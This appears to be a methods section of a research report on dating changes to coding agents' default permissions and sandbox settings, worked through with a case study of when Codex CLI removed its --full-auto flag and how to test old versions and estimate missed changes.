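Mboizi's news report quotes Anthropic's remark that "many users are clicking through reflexively", and the November copy contains the same words, so the remark was public by 10 August. Mboizi also reports the same 97% approval rate, but the article doesn't show whether the other figures around the quotation are unchanged.

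### Tracking documents at scale

Researchers have tracked privacy policies for years, and their methods can be adapted to agents' documentation. Amos and colleagues used the Wayback Machine's index to assemble 1,071,488 policies from more than 130,000 websites. For each site, they took the capture nearest the middle of each half-year. They stopped their crawler whenever the archive redirected it to a capture from another period, which happened with 3% of the home pages. Without that check, they would have assigned some policies to the wrong dates.

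Their sampling would be too coarse for coding agents, since Gemini CLI can have about 26 stable releases in half a year. Their test for a significant update, which requires two versions to be 95% similar or less, would also miss most changes to a default. If a vendor replaced "off by default" with "on by default" in a 1,500-word page, the two versions would be more than 99% similar.

Tao and colleagues used a method better suited to small edits. They studied 74 versions of privacy policies from companies that offer language models, including 22 from OpenAI and 13 from Anthropic. Their program removed footers and similar material, split each version into sentences, and paired each changed sentence with the most similar one in the next version. Two of the researchers then classified the 3,463 edits by hand. This method shows a change from "off" to "on" as one modified sentence.

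Research has found that companies often updated their policies when they launched products, while edits prompted by regulators tended to come later. If permissions documentation also changes around product launches, a researcher could start with the archived captures from around each major release.

*PixelConfig*, a study of the Meta Pixel, is the closest precedent because it reconstructs settings from archived code instead of descriptions. Meta announced Core Setup, a restriction on data collection, in May 2024, but the corresponding setting appears in captures from July 2023. An archive can therefore show that a vendor began a rollout ten months before announcing it. The study also gives a reason not to treat a setting's absence from the archive as evidence that a feature didn't exist. Meta introduced a tool for setting up events in April 2019, but the setting the researchers linked to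 it doesn't appear in captures until January 2023. People could presumably use the tool in between, so the code must have worked differently then.

Web archives can help recover a coding agent's remote settings only if those settings were at a public address that crawlers visit. Settings that the agent downloads after the user logs in will not be in a web archive.

The surest way to get short intervals between archived copies is to start collecting before anyone needs them. Open Terms Archive does this for the terms of online services and keeps the versions in git repositories. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) relied on the Wayback Machine for policies up to February 2020 and then on its own monthly crawl until December 2021. Monthly copies would leave intervals of about 30 days, and agents' documentation changes faster than privacy policies. A script that saves a vendor's plain-text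 export every night would reduce the intervals to one day.

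## How are conflicting sources reconciled?

A repository, a package registry and a documentation page can each give a different date for the same change, and articles by outsiders often add another. Researchers can resolve many of these conflicts by working out which event, and which form of the product, each source refers to. To resolve the rest, they have to read the code or run the program.

### One record per change

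| Field | What to enter |
| --- | --- |
| Product and surface | The agent and the way people run it, such as Codex CLI, `codex exec` |
| Platform | The operating systems on which someone has checked the change |
| User group | Plan, trust state, and whether users are new or have saved settings |
| Old and new value | Approval policy and sandbox mode, before and after |
| Code date | Last evidence of the old value in the main branch, and first evidence of the new one |
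| Release date | The same for published versions, with one entry per release channel |
| Rollout date | The same for users, with one entry per group |
| Documentation date | The same for the vendor's documentation, with one entry per page |

Each date needs its own source and confidence grade, since npm may give a release time to the second while nothing is known about the rollout. If nobody has checked a platform or user group, the entry should be "not checked" rather than "all".

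A stable release date of "unknown" is also different from "none", which means that no stable version carried the default. Between Codex 0.146.0 and 0.147.0, OpenAI merged #36935, "Trust undecided local projects automatically", and #36960, "Prompt before trusting local project directories". In the release notes for 0.147.0, OpenAI announced only that unfamiliar projects now need explicit trust. If the titles are accurate, a looser default was briefly in the code but not in any stable version. Its record would have a code date and "none" as the stable release date. It is unknown whether an alpha version carried it.

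### Grades of confidence

| Grade | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| High | The code, the package or a run of the program shows both values, and an independent source of another kind agrees |
| Medium | One source with direct access shows the change, such as a diff, the vendor's release notes or someone's comparison of two builds |
| Low | Only a documentation page, a commit title or an inference supports it |
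| Lead | Only second-hand accounts support it |

What counts as direct access depends on the kind of date. For a release date, it is the registry's timestamp for that version. A documentation date needs two captures of the same URL, and the researcher must check that the later capture doesn't contain older text. A rollout date needs logs from users' machines or the vendor's confirmation that the rollout has happened, so an announcement of a planned rollout supports only a low grade.

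Two articles count as one source if one relies on the other. Vaughan's account of the stricter Linux and Windows sandboxes in Codex 0.150.0 cites a guide by Crosley, so adding that guide to the record would not raise the grade.

A lead can also turn out to be a misreading. Vaughan's article on 0.147.0 opens by describing a trust check that blocks the use of credentials in untrusted repositories. One line in the release notes covers two pull requests, one that requires explicit trust for unfamiliar projects and another that enforces an organisation's login restrictions before Codex uses any credentials. Vaughan treats them as separate measures later in the article, so the opening probably combines them by mistake. A history that repeated the opening would include a rule that may never have existed.

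### Which intervals can a researcher combine?

Two intervals can narrow each other only if they date the same event. Suppose one archive's captures place an edit to a page between 3 and 29 March, and another archive's captures of the same address place it between 10 March and 4 April. The edit must fall within both intervals, so it happened between 10 and 29 March. The combined interval runs from the later start to the earlier end.

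A documentation interval cannot narrow a release date in this way, because vendors edit their documentation before, during or long after a release. For example, *The --full-auto Deprecation* (Vaughan, 2026) already explained on 2 May how to migrate from Codex's `--full-auto` flag. OpenAI's documentation still recommended the flag for unattended runs in a copy from 21 May, but a copy of its *Non-interactive mode* page from 26 May described the flag as deprecated. That page's documentation date therefore seems to lie between 21 and 26 May, although one copy is a web page and the other a Markdown file, which OpenAI may update separately.

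Intersecting "by 2 May" with "21 to 26 May" leaves no date, so the mistake is obvious. If the two intervals had overlapped, the result would have looked precise and nobody would have noticed the error.

If two intervals date the same event but don't overlap, one copy is stale, the default changed more than once, or a source is wrong. Intervals date the same event only if they concern the same surface, platform and user group, so evidence about Claude Code on macOS can't narrow a date for Windows.

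The date of one event can still limit the date of another in one direction. A version built from the main branch can't contain a change that hasn't reached that branch. If commits place a change between 20 July and 10 August, and a version published on 31 July contains it, the change reached the branch between 20 and 31 July. This inference fails if the vendor built the version from another branch or from private code. It also fails for rollouts by remote switch, which can come before the change in the code.

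### When did OpenAI remove `--full-auto`?

Vaughan gives conflicting accounts of when OpenAI removed the flag. In his article on 0.147.0, he reports that it was removed in that version, on 7 August 2026. In his article on permission hardening, he attributes the removal to pull request #36054 and places it in 0.152.0-alpha.

The pull request number resolves the conflict. In its release notes for 0.147.0, OpenAI lists #36054 among the changes since 0.146.0 and tells users to switch to `--sandbox workspace-write`. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.147.0-alpha.3* (2026), which compares successive builds, provides independent evidence. In that test version, published on 31 July, `codex exec` no longer accepted the flag and shell completion no longer offered it. OpenAI was still publishing test versions of 0.151.0 on 28 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.151.0-alpha.11* (2026), so a 0.152.0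 alpha would almost certainly have come at least three weeks after the removal reached ordinary users.

Both articles could be right if OpenAI had restored the flag after 0.147.0 and removed it again. But a second removal would normally have a new pull request number, and Vaughan cites #36054. These checks would rule it out:

1. Find the commit for #36054 in a full clone and run `git tag --contains` on it. The list should include `rust-v0.147.0` but not `rust-v0.146.0`.
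2. Read the command-line parser of `codex exec` at both tags and at the latest one, in case a later commit brought the flag back.
3. Run `codex exec --full-auto` with a harmless task in both versions. Version 0.146.0 should print a warning, and 0.147.0 should stop with an error before it contacts a model.

Version numbers are a safer guide than dates to whether an installation accepted `--full-auto`. Vaughan dates 0.146.1 to 5 August, five days after the alpha that no longer accepted the flag. Judging by its number, 0.146.1 was probably a patch to the older release line, and if so it still accepted the flag. A script using the flag on 6 August could therefore have failed under the alpha or worked under the patch.

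#### Three places for one flag

The question "when did OpenAI remove `--full-auto`?" is also incomplete, because several commands had the flag. In October 2025, *Sandbox & approvals* listed it for the main program and for `codex sandbox`, a helper that runs a single command inside the sandbox. By 22 May 2026, OpenAI's *Command line options* listed it only under `codex exec`, as a deprecated flag.

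The interactive program lost the `--full-auto` flag before `codex exec` did. Vaughan attributes the first removal to #20133, in version 0.128.0. Simplified Guide, a tutorial site, found that its installed copy of Codex rejected `codex --full-auto`, while the manual still listed `codex exec --full-auto` for compatibility. The tutorial fits a version between the two removals. Whether the flag appeared to work that May would therefore have depended on which of the two commands someone tested.

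Vaughan is also inconsistent about when OpenAI deprecated `--full-auto`. He gives 0.128 in one article and 0.138 in his article on 0.147.0. The release notes for 0.128.0 list #20133 under the title "deprecate --full-auto", so 0.128.0 is right.

#### Was the flag undocumented?

Vaughan also claims in the article on permission hardening that `--full-auto` was never part of the documented interface and that the help text did not list it. The first claim is wrong, because *Sandbox & approvals* lists the flag in its table of common settings, and in March 2026 OpenAI still used it as the example of the "Auto" preset.

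The second part is wrong for at least some versions. In the parser, the flag had a description of the kind that Codex prints as help text. Pull request #6523 corrected that description, and according to its summary, `codex --help` and `codex exec --help` should now show the right one. Vaughan may have looked at a later version, after OpenAI had removed or hidden the flag.

The same pull request helps establish what the flag did. The flag's outdated help text had paired `workspace-write` with the approval policy `on-failure`, while the interactive program's code set `on-request`. In `codex exec`, which never prompts, the flag allowed edits in the workspace.

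Vaughan's May article instead equates `--full-auto` with `danger-full-access` and no approvals. A different flag, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, has that effect, and Codex's parser rejected commands that combined the two flags. A history that repeated this mistake would present the removal of `--full-auto`, a redundant shortcut, as the end of an unrestricted mode that was still available under its own name.

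The record for `codex exec` then looks like this:

| Field | Entry | Basis | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform and user group | Not checked separately | – | – |
| Old value | The flag selects `workspace-write`, with no prompts and a warning | Parser and OpenAI's reference | High |
| New value | Codex rejects the flag; the default is unchanged | Release notes, comparison of builds | Medium until someone runs both versions |
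| Code date | By 31 July 2026; the start needs a full clone | Tech Dev Notes | Medium |
| Release date, alpha | 31 July 2026 | Tech Dev Notes | Medium |
| Release date, stable | 0.147.0, on 7 August 2026 | Release notes for the version, Vaughan for the day | Medium for the version, lead for the day |
| Rollout date | When each user updates | Inference from the parser | Low |
| Documentation date | After 3 September 2026 on the Chinese page | OpenAI | Low |

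The last entry comes from OpenAI's *非交互模式*, the Chinese page on non-interactive mode. A copy from 3 September, nearly four weeks after the stable release, still describes the flag as available but deprecated. The English page may have changed earlier, so it needs its own entry.

### Running an old version

A behavioural check can catch errors in a reading of the code, as well as overrides that the reader didn't know about. It works best on a virtual machine that the researcher can reset after each run:

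1. Install the exact version, and check the version number again at the end, in case the agent has updated itself.
2. Start with no saved settings, and put a small throwaway repository in the project folder.
3. Answer the trust screen and write down the answer.
4. Request each action on a fixed list in a new session.
5. Reset the machine and repeat the list with the other version.

For Codex 0.15.0, the code leads to these predictions:

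| Action | Folder the user trusted | Folder the user declined to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a project file | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Run a script that only reads files | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Create a file in the project | Goes ahead | Prompt |
| Create a file in `/tmp` | Goes ahead | Prompt |
| Create a file in the home folder | Prompt | Prompt |
| Fetch a web page with a shell command | Prompt | Prompt |

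The predictions about files in declined folders are most worth testing, because users later reported that Codex blocked edits to those files without asking. The notes should therefore distinguish a prompt from a silent failure. They should also mark runs where the model never attempted the action, since those provide no information about permissions.

Under `on-request`, the model decides when to ask for approval, so one run per action is not enough. Even ten runs without an approval prompt are weak evidence that the agent never asks. If it asked 26% of the time, ten independent runs would still produce no prompt about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

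The sandbox is easier to test, because `codex sandbox` runs a chosen command in it without involving a model. On macOS, according to *Command line options*, the option `--log-denials` also prints what the sandbox blocked. These tests show what a sandbox mode allows, but the researcher still has to establish which mode a new session would start in. In an interactive session, the command `/status` lists the folders that the agent can write to.

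#### What can spoil the test

Retired models are probably the hardest obstacle. An old version of Codex may request a model that OpenAI no longer offers, and under `on-request` a newer model may trigger approval prompts at different points. Codex can also connect to other providers' models, so a researcher could set up a small local server that returns the same prepared commands to both versions. Any difference in the results would then come from the client, but the test would not show how often the original model triggered those prompts.

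Codex also needs a login, through either a ChatGPT plan or an API key (a code that identifies a paying account). A key is convenient for testing, but it can't reproduce a default that depends on the plan. Codex stores the login in the same folder as its settings, so emptying the folder removes both. In newer versions of `codex exec`, the `--ignore-user-config` flag skips the settings file but keeps the login, and `--ignore-rules` skips saved command rules. With older versions, the researcher has to log in again after each reset.

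An old program can behave like a new one when it downloads current remote settings. Blocking the download shows only the program's fallback, which may differ from the remote value used at the time, so the record should have a gap for any default that depended on a remote setting.

Running the test in an isolated environment can affect the result. In October 2025, Codex enforced its sandbox on Linux with two kernel features, Landlock and seccomp. *Sandbox & approvals* warns that the sandbox may not work inside a Docker container, because the container may not give Codex access to those features. A researcher who ran the test in Docker could therefore see a failure that ordinary Linux users never had. A full virtual machine avoids this problem because it has its own kernel, but that kernel must be recent enough to support both features. A result from Linux is not evidence about Windows, or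 about macOS, where Codex uses Apple's Seatbelt to enforce its sandbox.

### How many changes are still missing?

Comparing two separately made lists of changes can give a rough estimate of how many changes are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher finds 12 changes to an agent's default permissions in its git history, and a colleague finds 8 in its archived documentation. Six changes are on both lists, so together they have found 12 + 8 − 6 = 14. The git search found 6 of the 8 documented changes, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all changes, the total would be 12 / 0.75 = 16, and two changes would be missing from both lists.

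The calculation assumes that a change's chance of being in one list doesn't depend on whether it is in the other. This is rarely true of default permissions. A prominent change, such as letting the agent edit files in trusted folders, is easy to find in the code and likely to be in the documentation. A change that affects only people with unusual combinations of settings is easy to miss in both. The overlap therefore consists mostly of prominent changes, which makes the git search appear more thorough than it was.

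Here is an invented history with 20 changes that would produce exactly the same two lists:

| Changes | Actual number | Found in git | Found in documentation | Found in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prominent | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Obscure | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 8 | 6 |

The estimate is still 16, but six changes are missing instead of two, and all six are obscure. Estimating the groups separately gives the right total here, 20, from 8 × 5 / 5 = 8 and 4 × 3 / 1 = 12. But this is unreliable with so few changes. If the lists had shared two obscure changes instead of one, the estimate for that group would have been 6.

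The estimate is also too low if the researcher uses the documentation to decide what to search for in git, because this increases the overlap. It is too high if the two people record one change under different names and fail to match the entries. The calculation should exclude changes that a vendor makes only from its servers, since no search of the repository could have found them.
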